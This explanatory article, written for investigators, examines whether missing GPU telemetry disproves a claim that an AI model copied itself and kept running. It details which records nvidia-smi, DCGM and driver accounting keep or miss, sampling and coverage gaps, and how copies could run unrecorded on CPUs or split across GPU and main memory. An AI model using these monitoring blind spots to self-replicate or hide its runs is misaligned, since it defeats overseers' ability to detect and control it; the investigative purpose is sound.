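# How a copied AI model can run without leaving GPU records, and what the missing records prove

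## What GPU telemetry records and which runs it can miss

AI self-replication means that an AI model copies itself to a place where the copy can keep running independently. An investigator can check a claim that this happened against hardware records, because large models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU's driver, the software that connects the chip to the operating system, can report which programs use the chip, how much memory they take and how busy they keep it. These measurements and logs are called GPU telemetry. Sometimes the telemetry contains no sign of the copy. How much that matters depends on which records a run would normally leave and whether anyone was collecting them on the right machines at the right time.

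### Weights, inference and why models run on GPUs

A trained language model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training. They are stored in files that range from a few gigabytes to many hundreds. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, 7 billion weights take up 14 gigabytes and 70 billion take up 140. The files do nothing until a program loads the weights into memory and feeds in some text. The model then produces output, a process called inference, by writing one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, roughly three quarters of an English word.

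For each token, the program reads the weights it needs from memory and multiplies them with intermediate results. A GPU speeds this up because most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so it can spread them over thousands of small arithmetic units. Its own memory also supplies data to those units many times faster than main memory supplies an ordinary processor (CPU). But the arithmetic does not require a GPU, so a missing GPU record does not by itself prove that the model did not run.

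### What an ordinary run leaves

The simplest case is a model that fits on one card from NVIDIA, the largest maker of GPUs for AI. When the program first calls on the card, the driver initialises it if it was idle, which can add one to three seconds per GPU, according to NVIDIA. The driver also creates a context, the data it uses to keep track of the program's work on the GPU. The process then appears in the driver's process list. According to the manual for nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's standard monitoring program, each entry gives the process number, type, name and the GPU memory it holds. On Windows machines in the display-oriented driver mode, the memory figure is missing because Windows manages the GPU memory.

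Next the weights move into GPU memory, and memory use rises by about their size, plus some working space for the text in progress. This is probably the most useful reading, since the weights normally stay in place between requests. But the driver may reserve a little memory even when nothing is running. Some model servers also reserve most of the card's memory in advance, which makes it hard to tell from the reading which model they hold. And NVIDIA notes that on systems where the operating system manages GPU memory directly, memory typically stays allocated after a process ends, so a high reading can outlast the run that caused it.

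Once requests come in, utilisation and power go up. Utilisation is the percentage of a short sample period during which at least one GPU program was executing. The period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product. Memory utilisation is a separate figure that measures the share of time spent reading or writing memory, not how full the memory is. The driver can also cause a burst of high utilisation when it scrubs the card's error-correcting memory during initialisation.

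A GPU's memory use and activity can differ widely. Sample output in NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter* shows a card drawing about 410 watts, with its matrix units active 93% of the time but only 4.8 of its roughly 40 gigabytes of memory in use. When a loaded model is waiting for a request, memory is full but utilisation is near zero. A model split between the GPU and main memory can give low readings for both GPU memory and utilisation.

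An ordinary run often leaves no entry from the GPU driver in the kernel log. The driver's best-known entries are Xid messages, which NVIDIA describes as reports of GPU errors caused by faulty hardware, the driver or the user's program. A model that loads and answers without an error may not produce any, so a kernel log without Xid messages is almost no evidence that a model didn't run.

### Which tools keep a record, and for how long

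Most of these readings pass through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which also underlies nvidia-smi, according to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide*. The driver can also keep per-process accounting, a list of GPU programs with statistics for each, under rules given in NVIDIA's *Accounting Statistics*. According to NVIDIA, administrators install its data-centre tool, the Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), on each server that houses NVIDIA GPUs. NVIDIA's *Fields and Watches* covers how DCGM collects and stores readings. DCGM's exporter makes them available to an outside monitoring system such as Prometheus, a common database for measurements over time. Xid messages go to the kernel's log buffer and, according to NVIDIA's *Working with Xid Errors*, typically from there to the system's log files, depending on the Linux distribution.

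| Record | Snapshot or history | Interval | How long it lasts | Default state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nvidia-smi, ordinary query | Snapshot | Once; every 5 seconds in repeat mode | Only if someone saves the output | Comes with the driver, runs on request |
| nvidia-smi, live device and process monitors | Running display | 1 second | Only if someone saves the output | Not running |
| nvidia-smi, background logger (experimental) | History | 10 seconds | Dated files on disk | Not running; omits memory use unless configured |
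| Per-process accounting | History | Whole life of each process | Until newer processes overwrite it or the driver unloads | Off |
| DCGM | Short history | Set by whoever requests the data | Limited buffer in main memory, lost when the service exits | Separate installation; collects the readings that clients request |
| DCGM exporter | Current values for another system to store | 30 seconds | As long as that other system keeps them | Separate deployment; no link from readings to Kubernetes workloads |
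| Xid messages | History of errors | On each error | As long as the system log | On |

The most common check is to run nvidia-smi after hearing of a suspicious run. It is also the weakest, because it shows only the card's state at that moment. If the process ended ten minutes earlier, the process list is empty, just as it would be if the process had never run.

Per-process accounting would answer the question far better, because an investigator can query its statistics after a process has ended. It is off by default, even though NVIDIA says it has no negative effect on GPU performance. Even when accounting is on, its records can be lost, because the driver holds both the setting and the statistics and loses them when it unloads. On Linux, the driver unloads once no program is using it, unless an administrator has enabled persistence mode, which is off after every reboot. If an administrator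 enables accounting but not persistence mode, and the suspect run is the only GPU program on the machine, the run's statistics disappear when it ends. Accounting is also unavailable when an administrator has used NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature to divide a card among several users.

DCGM can produce a similar per-process record, but only if someone enabled it before the workload began. The example in NVIDIA's *Feature Overview* includes start and end times 110 seconds apart, 15,758 joules of energy, average utilisation of 99% and a peak of about 213 megabytes of GPU memory. An investigator could use the memory figure to rule out a large language model held wholly on the card, because even 3 billion weights at 4 bits each need 1.5 gigabytes.

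Clusters that run on Kubernetes, software that distributes programs over many servers, may have the exporter even if no one planned for investigations. NVIDIA's management package for these clusters deploys it by default, according to Splunk's *Configure the DCGM Exporter (Kubernetes)*. NVIDIA's own examples for the exporter use old versions, but Netdata's *Nvidia Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM)* gives the same 30-second interval, and Netdata, a monitoring vendor, tests against recent versions.

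When the exporter collects every thirty seconds, a process that holds its weights in GPU memory for ten seconds has about a one-in-three chance of being recorded. A five-second burst of computing has at most a one-in-five chance of appearing in the utilisation data, because each reading covers at most the last second. A copy that stays loaded for an hour is present for about 120 collections. The sampling interval therefore matters a lot for a claim about a brief test run, but hardly at all for a claim about a copy that ran for days. The latter claim depends on whether the exporter covered that machine and whether the database still holds the data.

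Blank values also need care, because a dashboard that draws blanks and zeros as the same flat line hides whether a card was idle or not measured. DCGM's command-line monitor prints "N/A" when the hardware does not support a reading, when the service lacks permission, when no first sample exists yet, and in several other cases. The exporter's sample output lists a memory temperature of 9,223,372,036,854,775,794 degrees, evidently a placeholder for a missing value.

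### The stages of a replication claim

"The model replicated itself" can mean any of six things, and people who argue over a GPU log sometimes mean different ones.

1. Files copied: the weights now sit on another disk. Copying uses storage and usually the network, and needs no GPU.
2. Process started: a program is running at the new place, perhaps a model server, perhaps an agent harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions, memory and tools and carries out its commands. The program enters the GPU's process list only if it uses the GPU.
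3. Weights loaded: the model is in memory and ready. On a GPU, memory use rises.
4. Requests answered: the model produces tokens. On a GPU, utilisation and power rise with it.
5. Actions taken: the copy runs commands, sends messages or changes files. The harness does this with the CPU and the network.
6. Persistence over time: the copy still works after hours or days, possibly after a restart.

Of the stages in copying and running a model, GPU telemetry gives direct evidence only of loading the weights and answering requests. A long series of readings can support a claim of persistence, but only by repeatedly showing a loaded or working model. Idle GPUs therefore do not contradict a report that weights were stolen, since the files may be sitting unused on a disk. A record of 14 gigabytes in use and a busy card shows that something of that size ran, but not which model it was, who started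 it or what it did. Establishing that there is a full replica, meaning a second working instance that can run independently of the first, requires evidence on several of these stages.

### Three explanations of an empty record

The simplest explanation for an empty GPU record is that nothing ran, either because the model never made the copy or because the copy never loaded.

GPU telemetry can also be complete and correct but miss a run because it happened on other hardware. The model may have run on a CPU, a rented server or a stranger's machine. If the copy was an agent that calls a model over the internet, that model's weights never loaded on the suspect machine.

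The remaining explanation is that a run took place on a GPU within reach and no record of it survives. This can happen if accounting was off, newer processes filled the buffer, the DCGM service restarted, the run fell between two samples, or the database deleted old data before anyone looked. None of these causes requires concealment, and most follow from the defaults in the table.

An investigator can fairly easily tell a failed recorder from an idle card by checking the same record for a job that certainly ran. If Tuesday's log shows the scheduled training job on the same card and nothing else, the recorder was working that day. If the training job is missing too, the log can't be used to tell whether the suspect run happened. The check does not help with a run on hardware outside the record, so the investigator also has to find out which hardware the record covers.

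### Coverage

Coverage is the share of the relevant machines, chips and hours that a monitoring record includes. The claim being tested determines which ones are relevant. Suppose somebody alleges that a copy ran on one of a company's ten GPU servers at some time in the past four weeks. If eight of the servers export their readings and the database keeps two weeks of them, the record covers 80% of the servers for half the time, or 40% of the server-hours. If the allegation also includes staff laptops and cloud accounts, coverage is lower still and may be impossible to calculate. How much a given coverage should change belief in the allegation also depends on where a copy would be likely to run, so working it out takes a probability calculation.

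Fleet-wide products have the same limit. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* describes the software agent for its Fleet Intelligence service, which collects used GPU memory and much else, but only from enrolled machines. When the hardware is rented, the customer may hold the logs. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot GPU VMs* tells customers to install the NVIDIA driver in their virtual machines themselves, and the driver's Xid messages go to a log file inside the virtual machine.

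GPU telemetry can also cover some chips in a computer and miss others. NVML and the tools built on it report on NVIDIA GPUs. They don't cover GPUs from AMD or Intel, the graphics part of an Apple processor, or neural processing units (NPUs), the small blocks for AI arithmetic in many recent laptop and phone chips. All of these can run models of some size. On Apple's chips the CPU and GPU share one pool of memory, so even the right tool will not show separate GPU memory filling with weights. DCGM can monitor NVIDIA's own Grace CPUs, but not the Intel or AMD processor in an ordinary server.

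An investigator therefore needs to list every chip that could have run the model before reading any log, and then use the matching vendor's tool for each. On a Mac without an NVIDIA card, nvidia-smi can't show whether the model ran, because it only reports on NVIDIA GPUs.

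## Running a model on the CPU alone

A copy that runs entirely on the CPU does not appear in GPU records, even complete ones, and every computer that could hold a copy has a CPU. The plausibility of this explanation for missing records depends on which models a CPU can run and whether it runs them fast enough for the copy to have done what somebody alleges.

The best-known program for running a model on the CPU alone is llama.cpp, an open-source inference engine (software that loads a model's weights and computes its output). Georgi Gerganov began it in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA models locally, according to *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026). AMD (2026) says in a post about running llama.cpp on its server processors that the project has more than 1,700 contributors and works on anything from a Raspberry Pi to a two-socket server. Many people use it for ordinary work, so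 finding it on a machine is not suspicious in itself.

### From the weight file to the output

llama.cpp reads models from files in a format called GGUF. The specification from ggml, the project behind the format, puts everything needed to load a model into the file. A header comes first, with metadata such as the model's architecture and name. Then comes a list of the model's tensors (its arrays of weights) with the shape, number type and position of each, and after that the weights themselves. Very large models come as several numbered files. Developers usually build models in other software, so somebody has to convert the weights to GGUF before llama.cpp can use them.

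The engine usually maps the model file into memory instead of copying it all at once. The operating system assigns the file a range of memory addresses and fetches each part from disk when the program first uses it. If the machine has enough main memory, the whole file is soon loaded and the disk reads stop. If it doesn't, the system keeps dropping parts and fetching them again, so the model runs much more slowly. *Cacheable by Design?* (2026) measured 0.44 tokens per second for a 235-billion-parameter model that streamed most of its weights from disk.

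Next the engine processes the prompt, which is all the text given to the model before it answers. All the prompt's tokens are available at once, so the engine can fetch a block of weights and apply it to hundreds of tokens before fetching the next block. The speed of this stage depends mainly on how fast the processor can do arithmetic. The engine also saves intermediate results for every token in the key-value cache (KV cache), so it does not have to reprocess the same text for each new token.

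The model then writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the engine has to read the weights from memory again for every token, and the processor mostly waits for that data. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) puts a modern CPU at about a trillion arithmetic operations per second and its main memory at about 50 gigabytes per second, so the CPU needs to do about 20 operations per byte to stay busy. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and needs one multiplication and one addition per token, which is only 4 operations per byte.

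In practice, a CPU processes the prompt much faster than it generates text. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a server with two Intel Xeon processors and 96 cores. With 4-bit weights, the model processed its prompt at 88 tokens per second and generated text at 5 tokens per second.

### Quantisation

Quantisation stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits, so the model fits into less memory. It usually also speeds up text generation, because the engine moves fewer bytes per token.

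The simplest 4-bit format in llama.cpp, Q4_0, divides the weights into blocks of 32. Each block stores one shared scale, and each weight is stored as a whole number from −8 to 7. If the scale is 0.02, a weight of 0.071 is divided by it to give 3.55 and stored as 4, which the engine later turns back into 0.08. Rounding makes the file smaller but introduces an error, here 0.009. The scales take up space too, so a "4-bit" file uses more than 4 bits per weight. The popular Q4_K_M format also keeps some tensors at 6 bits, and *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) found that Q4_K_M files for three models used between 4.87 and 5.15 bits per weight.

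The loss of quality at this level is small. Kurt compared 13 formats of the Llama model on five benchmarks. Q4_K_M cut the file from about 15 to 4.6 gibibytes and lowered the average score from 69.5 to 69.2. That difference probably means little, since some 5-bit versions scored slightly above the original, which Kurt says is possibly noise. The smallest 3-bit format did much more harm, lowering the average to 65.5 and the score on a set of mathematical word problems from 77.6 to 68.3. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* used a more sensitive measure, perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, and found that Q4_K_M raised it by 1.9% to 4.8%.

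A 4-bit copy is therefore close to the original on short tasks. Kurt's benchmarks don't include long agent tasks, where small errors could add up over hundreds of steps.

### The bandwidth bound

Since the engine has to read the weights once for every token it writes, there is a simple upper limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an 8-billion-parameter model that takes up 4 gigabytes, on a phone whose memory supplies about 77 gigabytes per second. That bandwidth limits the model to about 19 tokens per second, however fast the phone's processor is. Real speeds are lower because the phone must also read the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text, and because the engine adds its own overhead.

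Shrinking the weights raises the limit on speed, but the actual speed may not rise as much. *Llama-Mobile* (2026) tested an 11-billion-parameter model on Graviton4, a server processor based on Arm's design. At 8 bits per weight, the model wrote 26.4 tokens per second and read 258 gigabytes per second from memory. At 2.7 bits, it wrote 36.8 tokens per second and read 120 gigabytes per second. It read about a third as much data per token but ran only 40% faster, probably because unpacking the compressed weights takes extra work.

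An investigator can use the bound to reject some claims. For example, a desktop with two channels of DDR4-2400 memory can read at most 38.4 gigabytes per second, so it can't run a 4.9-gigabyte model faster than 7.8 tokens per second, or about 680,000 tokens a day. If somebody alleges that a copy on this machine generated two million tokens in one day in a single conversation, the allegation is wrong about the machine, the model or the number of tokens.

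### Why mixture-of-experts models changed the picture

A dense model uses every weight to generate each token. If it had a trillion weights at 4.8 bits each, the server would have to read about 600 gigabytes from memory per token, so even with a bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second it could generate only about one token per second.

A mixture-of-experts model avoids most of this reading. Its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The engine reads only those experts and the parts that every token uses, which together are called the active parameters. All the experts still have to be in memory, because the choice changes from one token to the next. The model therefore needs a lot of memory but only moderate bandwidth. This suits server CPUs, because ordinary memory is cheap. *Achieving Cloud-Grade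 SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026) puts its price at about $3 per gigabyte, compared with $30 for the stacked memory on data-centre GPUs.

InventiveHQ's *MoE on CPU*, a company blog post, reports a test of five models on an old desktop with a six-core Intel i7-8700, run without a GPU. A mixture-of-experts model with 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active, generated 10.6 tokens per second. A dense model with 3.1 billion parameters generated 11.8, and one with 8 billion generated 4.2. All three speeds are between 54% and 59% of the bandwidth bound for that machine's memory. The mixture-of-experts model also solved 8 of 10 reasoning problems, while the dense model of similar speed solved 1, though ten problems are too few to show much about quality. The test covers only one machine, but more careful work supports the same rule.

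In *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict writing speed from the model file alone. They estimated the bytes read per token as the file size times the share of active parameters, plus the KV cache. On model families not used for fitting, the average error was 13% and 14% on two Apple computers and 36% on an NVIDIA card. Counting all parameters instead of the active ones raised the error to between 49% and 55%. Their runs used GPUs, so the results support counting only active parameters but don't establish any particular CPU speed.

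In *HiNa-MoE*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured how long expert layers from several large models take to run on the CPUs of Intel servers. The time hardly changed when each expert handled 16 tokens instead of one, as one would expect if reading the weights takes most of the time. Their improved code used up to 96% of the bandwidth they had measured on the machine, so software can get very close to the limit for this part of a model.

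They also measured a bottleneck in large servers with several processor sockets, where each processor has its own memory and reaches the others' memory through a slower link. On their two-socket server, a processor could read 234 gigabytes per second from its own memory but only 95 from the other's. On a four-socket server, the speeds were 158 and 32. An engine not designed for this can be very slow even on expensive hardware. This may be why Kurt's 96-core server generated only 5.1 tokens per second with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while InventiveHQ's old desktop generated 4.2 with the same model in the same format.

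### A trillion parameters on one processor

Kimi-K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with open weights, has about 1.04 trillion parameters. For each token its router selects 8 of 384 experts, which makes about 32 billion active parameters. In the Q4_K_M format it takes up 578.57 gibibytes, according to *1T MoE Kimi-K2.5 CPU Inference*. The bound follows in four steps:

1. 578.57 gibibytes are about 621 billion bytes.
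2. Divided by 1.04 trillion parameters, this gives about 0.6 bytes per parameter.
3. 32 billion active parameters at 0.6 bytes each make about 19 gigabytes to read per token.
4. At 576 gigabytes per second, the limit is about 30 tokens per second.

Supermicro's *CPU Information* lists the bandwidth used in the last step for several AMD EPYC 9005 processors with DDR5-6000 memory. The machine in the published tests has an EPYC 9175F with faster memory. AMD lists its memory bandwidth as 614 gigabytes per second, which raises the limit to about 32.

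The best measured speed is 12.94 tokens per second, with a slightly smaller file. *Why EPYC 9175F's 512MB L3 Cache Accelerates MoE Inference* reports this speed for the model in the Q4_K_S format, which took up about 522 gibibytes, running with 16 threads (a thread is a stream of work that the operating system assigns to a processor core). The model had to read about 17 gigabytes per token, which limited it to 36 tokens per second, so it reached 36% of the limit. With 13 threads it still wrote 11.67 tokens per second, so the extra cores added little.

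The author hoped the processor's unusually large cache, 512 megabytes of fast memory on the chip, would hold all the active experts, but concluded that it can't because each token needs about 16 gigabytes. The author still attributes part of the speed to the cache, but doesn't compare the processor with one that has less cache.

The model ran much slower with longer text. In the other article, the Q4_K_M version took about 44 minutes to process a prompt of 16,148 tokens and then wrote only 2.44 tokens per second. The author attributes this to the work of attending to a long text. Reading the KV cache cannot fully explain the slowdown, because the cache was only about 4 gigabytes, a fifth of the weight data the engine reads for each token. The benchmark command printed in the article also assigns part of the work to a GPU, so this run may not have been CPU-only. If a GPU did help, the CPU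 alone would have been even slower.

Both articles report one person's tests on one machine, and a well-tuned system might do noticeably better. But they show that a trillion-parameter model can run this way on a server that the author prices at about $15,000. The server also had a 96-gigabyte NVIDIA card, which the author left unused in the 12.94-token test. Someone who looked only at that card's telemetry would have seen an idle GPU while the model was answering.

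### More cores do not always help

In February 2026, the user lu_zero (2026) asked on the chip maker Ampere's forum why a model ran so slowly on a 128-core AmpereOne server. The model was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has about 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and was stored in a 4-bit file of 18.3 gibibytes. With 96 threads, it generated 7.34 tokens per second. Another user suggested about 32 threads, saying that too many threads run into the memory limit. With 32 threads, generation sped up by 6% to 7.78 tokens per second, but prompt reading slowed from 125 to 90 tokens per second.

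The software, or the distance between cores and memory, is a more likely cause of these speeds than total memory bandwidth. Three billion active parameters in this file take up about 1.7 gigabytes, so at 7.34 tokens per second the server was reading only 12 or 13 gigabytes of weights per second, less than InventiveHQ's desktop read. Later in the discussion, lu_zero tried a newer version of llama.cpp and kept the program and its data in one region of the server. A closely related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then generated 15.55 tokens per second, about twice the earlier speed, from a file that was 30% larger.

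A single slow benchmark can mislead an investigator. If a test on the suspect machine gives 7 tokens per second, a better-configured copy might still have reached 15. The bandwidth bound is a safer basis for ruling out a given speed, because no configuration can exceed it in a single conversation.

### How long an agent task would take

Suppose a task requires a copy working as an agent to read 200,000 tokens of new text, such as files and command output, and write 100,000 tokens of reasoning and instructions. The table shows how long that would take at the measured speeds.

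| Model and format | Processor | Threads | Reading, tokens/s | Writing, tokens/s | Hours for the task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5, Q4_K_S | AMD EPYC 9175F | 16 | 24.4 | 12.9 | 4.4 | *Why EPYC 9175F's 512MB L3 Cache Accelerates MoE Inference* |
| Kimi-K2.5, Q4_K_M, long text | AMD EPYC 9175F | 13 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 20 | *1T MoE Kimi-K2.5 CPU Inference* |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 4-bit | AmpereOne, 128 cores | 96 | 125 | 7.3 | 4.2 | lu_zero |
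| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 4-bit | AmpereOne, 128 cores | 32 | 90 | 7.8 | 4.2 | lu_zero |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 5-bit | AmpereOne, 128 cores | 32 | 131 | 15.6 | 2.2 | lu_zero |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Q4_K_M | Two Intel Xeon 8488C, 96 cores | – | 88 | 5.1 | 6.1 | Kurt |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16-bit | Two Intel Xeon 8488C, 96 cores | – | 80 | 2.8 | 10.5 | Kurt |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, Q4_K_M | Intel i7-8700, 6 cores | 6 | – | 10.6 | 2.6 for writing alone | InventiveHQ |

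Only Kurt's rows come from a research paper, and the others are single-machine tests by individuals or a company. Most of the measurements used short texts, but a real agent accumulates a long history, so for a model of Kimi's size, the 20 hours in the second row may be more realistic than the 4.4 hours in the first.

The calculation assumes that the engine processes each piece of text only once. llama.cpp can do this by keeping the KV cache between requests, as long as the new request begins with the same text as the old one. After the 44-minute prompt, for example, the engine had to process only 356 new tokens for the next request to Kimi. If the agent harness changes something near the beginning, such as the time of day, the engine has to process everything after it again. An agent whose harness did this at every step would be practically unusable on a CPU.

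All of these tasks finish within a day. A copy running on a CPU would be far too slow for some purposes, such as reacting to a defender within seconds, but it could complete a few tasks per day, such as writing programs, sending messages or looking for other machines. Slowness alone is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a claim that a copy ran for weeks.

A copy can also handle many conversations at once, because they can share one pass over the weights. AMD ran 128 conversations in parallel with a 16-bit version of the Llama 8B model on a 128-core EPYC 9755. Its published totals imply that the standard CPU code generated about 465 tokens per second overall, or fewer than 4 per conversation. Supermicro lists the processor's memory bandwidth as 576 gigabytes per second, which limits a single conversation to about 36 tokens per second. An investigator therefore needs to know how many conversations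 ran in parallel before applying this limit to a total number of tokens. Mixture-of-experts models gain less from running conversations in parallel, because different conversations use different experts.

### Which copies a CPU can carry

A machine can run a model only if it has enough memory. A 4-bit model with 8 billion parameters needs about 5 gigabytes and fits on almost any recent laptop. The 30-billion-parameter model in InventiveHQ's test needs about 19 gigabytes, so it fits on a machine with 32. Kimi-K2.5 needs over 500 gigabytes, which only large servers have. An organisation can usually use its inventory to list the machines with that much memory, and there may be only a few for an investigator to check.

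Whether the model is useful then depends on memory bandwidth. A dense model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 42 gigabytes at 4.84 bits per parameter, so it would fit into the 64 gigabytes of InventiveHQ's desktop. But it would generate less than one token per second there, and 100,000 tokens would take more than 30 hours at best. On the EPYC 9175F, the limit for the same model is about 14 tokens per second. Consumer processors generally have only two memory channels (*FreeToken*, 2026), while this EPYC has twelve.

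Running a model on the CPU alone is realistic for small models on ordinary computers and for large open-weight mixture-of-experts models on servers with a lot of memory. Missing GPU records alone therefore don't disprove a claim that a copied model ran in one of these ways.

Outsiders can't do this calculation for the leading closed models. Their developers don't publish the total number of parameters, which is needed to work out how much memory a copy would take, or the number of active parameters, which is needed to work out the speed limit. An investigator can only estimate what size of model a given server could hold. At 0.6 bytes per parameter, a server with 768 gigabytes of memory could hold a model of up to about 1.3 trillion parameters.

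A copy of a closed model would also need an engine that supports its architecture. InventiveHQ notes that older versions of llama.cpp refuse to load newer open models for this reason. A closed model's architecture may not be in any public version. Somebody, or the model itself, would then have to write the code to support it and convert the weights. The developer knows the architecture and both parameter counts, so it can check whether a copy would fit on a particular server and how fast it could run there.

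## Splitting a model between GPU, main memory and disk

Many computers have too little GPU memory for a large model, but enough main memory for the part that doesn't fit. An inference engine can use both at once by offloading, which means keeping part of the weights in main memory or on disk instead of in GPU memory. A copy that runs this way usually still leaves a GPU record, but the record shows less GPU memory in use, and often less activity, than the size of the model would suggest.

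An early system of this kind, *FlexGen* (2023), spread the weights of OPT-175B, a Meta model with 175 billion parameters, over a 16-gigabyte GPU, main memory and a disk. It generated one token per second in total, and only by working on 144 texts at once, so each text gained a token about every two and a half minutes. An agent has to read each answer before it takes its next step, so it would have made almost no progress at that speed. Newer systems are much faster, partly because they use the CPU for some of the computing and partly because mixture-of-experts models need fewer weights per token.

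### Some layers on the GPU, the rest on the CPU

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. The simplest split puts some layers in GPU memory and the others in main memory. The GPU computes its layers and passes the intermediate result to the CPU, which computes the rest. That result is far smaller than the weights, so it transfers quickly. *Layer-wise CPU-GPU Scheduling for LLM Inference on Memory-Limited Consumer GPUs* (Sugiura, Tokusashi and Matsutani, 2026) measured 0.005 milliseconds for each transfer on a desktop computer.

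Because the layers run one after another, their times add up. For a dense model, the bandwidth bound therefore becomes a sum:

time per token ≈ (bytes on GPU ÷ GPU bandwidth) + (bytes in main memory ÷ main-memory bandwidth) + (bytes on disk ÷ disk bandwidth)

Suppose a dense model takes up 40 gigabytes. A GPU with a bandwidth of 1,000 gigabytes per second holds 10 of them, and main memory with a bandwidth of 80 gigabytes per second holds the other 30.

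1. The GPU reads its part in 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.01 seconds.
2. The CPU reads its part in 30 ÷ 80 = 0.375 seconds.
3. A token therefore takes 0.385 seconds, which makes 2.6 tokens per second.
4. The GPU is busy for 0.01 of those 0.385 seconds, or 2.6% of the time.

If main memory has room for only 16 of the 30 gigabytes, the engine must read the other 14 from disk for every token. At 5 gigabytes per second, that read takes 2.8 seconds, and each token takes about 3 seconds in total. Generating 100,000 tokens would then take three and a half days and require 1,400 terabytes of disk reads, which can also leave records.

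The same calculation for other splits of this imaginary model gives:

| On GPU (GB) | In main memory (GB) | On disk (GB) | Seconds per token | Tokens/s | GPU busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 25 | 100% |
| 36 | 4 | 0 | 0.086 | 11.6 | 42% |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.270 | 3.7 | 7% |
| 10 | 30 | 0 | 0.385 | 2.6 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 16 | 14 | 3.010 | 0.33 | 0.3% |

Moving a tenth of a 40-gigabyte model's weights to main memory more than halves its speed, because the CPU takes longer to process those 4 gigabytes than the GPU takes to process the other 36.

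Yildiz, Spadaccino and colleagues measured such curves in *Towards Multi-Model LLM Schedulers* (2026). They ran three models on two servers with the same CPU but different GPUs, and varied the share of layers on the GPU from none to all. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the speed rose sharply only as the last layers moved to the GPU, much as in the table. With a 39-gigabyte Llama 2 model, almost the size of the one in the example, the speed rose more evenly. The sum can't explain this difference, because it depends only on the share of the weights in each place, not on the model's size. It does explain why the more powerful GPU lost a larger share of its speed when part of the model moved to the CPU.

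An engine can also take less time than the sum by copying layers while it computes. The method of Sugiura and colleagues keeps some layers on the GPU, computes others on the CPU, and copies the rest to the GPU while the CPU is working. The time per token is then roughly the larger of the total computing time and the total copying time. For a 30-billion-parameter model, this was 1.5 times as fast as a fixed split. It would hardly help in the 40-gigabyte example, because the 30 gigabytes must be read from main memory for every token, whichever processor uses them, and that alone takes 0.375 seconds.

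### Experts in main memory

Mixture-of-experts models allow a better split. The GPU holds the weights that every token uses, including those for attention, the part of each layer that relates a token to the earlier text. Main memory holds the experts, which make up most of the file.

When a token needs an expert that is not on the GPU, the engine can either copy the expert there or compute it on the CPU and send the result to the GPU. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) describes both methods and notes that sending results moves much less data than sending weights. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *RapidMoE* that copying eight experts for one layer of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, takes 12.3 milliseconds over PCIe 4.0, the link between a graphics card and the rest of the computer. The model has 58 layers with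 experts, so copying alone would take about 0.7 seconds per token.

Computing the experts on the CPU avoids this delay, but then the GPU has to wait for the CPU. Wang and colleagues found a GPU utilisation of only 10–20% when the CPU handled half the experts in each layer. In *IsoMoE*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed a 30-billion-parameter model handling eight requests together. The CPU's work on the experts took up 82% of each generation step when all experts were in main memory, and still took up 49% with 13.5 gibibytes of experts on the GPU. *Automated Tensor Scheduling for Hybrid CPU-GPU LLM Inference on Consumer Devices* (2026) also identifies the CPU as the new bottleneck.

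Two runs of the same model can use different amounts of GPU memory. By default, llama.cpp checks how much GPU memory is free at startup and uses that to set how many experts to put there. When Gu and colleagues first had an idle program occupy 4 gibibytes of GPU memory, llama.cpp kept 4.1 gibibytes more of the experts in main memory.

The split can change what the model writes. The CPU and GPU round their results slightly differently, and a tiny difference can make the router pick another expert. After llama.cpp moved the experts of 12 layers to the GPU, only 5 of 56 answers to maths problems stayed the same, although the model always chose the most probable token. Restarting the engine with the same split left all 56 answers unchanged. An investigator might run a suspect model again to see whether it produces a text that the copy allegedly wrote. A different text is weak evidence against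 the claim unless the split was also the same.

### A 35-billion-parameter model on one RTX 3090

*Benchmarking Qwen 3.6 35B MoE (3B active) on an RTX 3090*, a blog post from July 2026, shows how well this works on a consumer card. The card has 24 gigabytes of memory and the 4-bit model file takes up 19.5 gibibytes, so the whole model fits but leaves little room for the context, the text the model can take into account at once. To make room, the author moved the experts of some of the model's 40 layers to the CPU. The tests used two versions of llama.cpp, one built on CUDA, NVIDIA's interface for programming GPUs, and one on Vulkan, an open alternative.

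| Version | Layers with experts on the CPU | Reading, tokens/s | Writing, tokens/s | Context, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulkan | 0 | 2,787 | 122 | 51,200 |
| Vulkan | 12 | 607 | 66 | 262,144 |
| Vulkan | 20 | – | 51 | 262,144 |
| CUDA | 0 | 3,360 | 140 | 89,600 |
| CUDA | 10 | 1,154 | 89 | 262,144 |
| CUDA | 12 | 1,008 | 85 | 262,144 |

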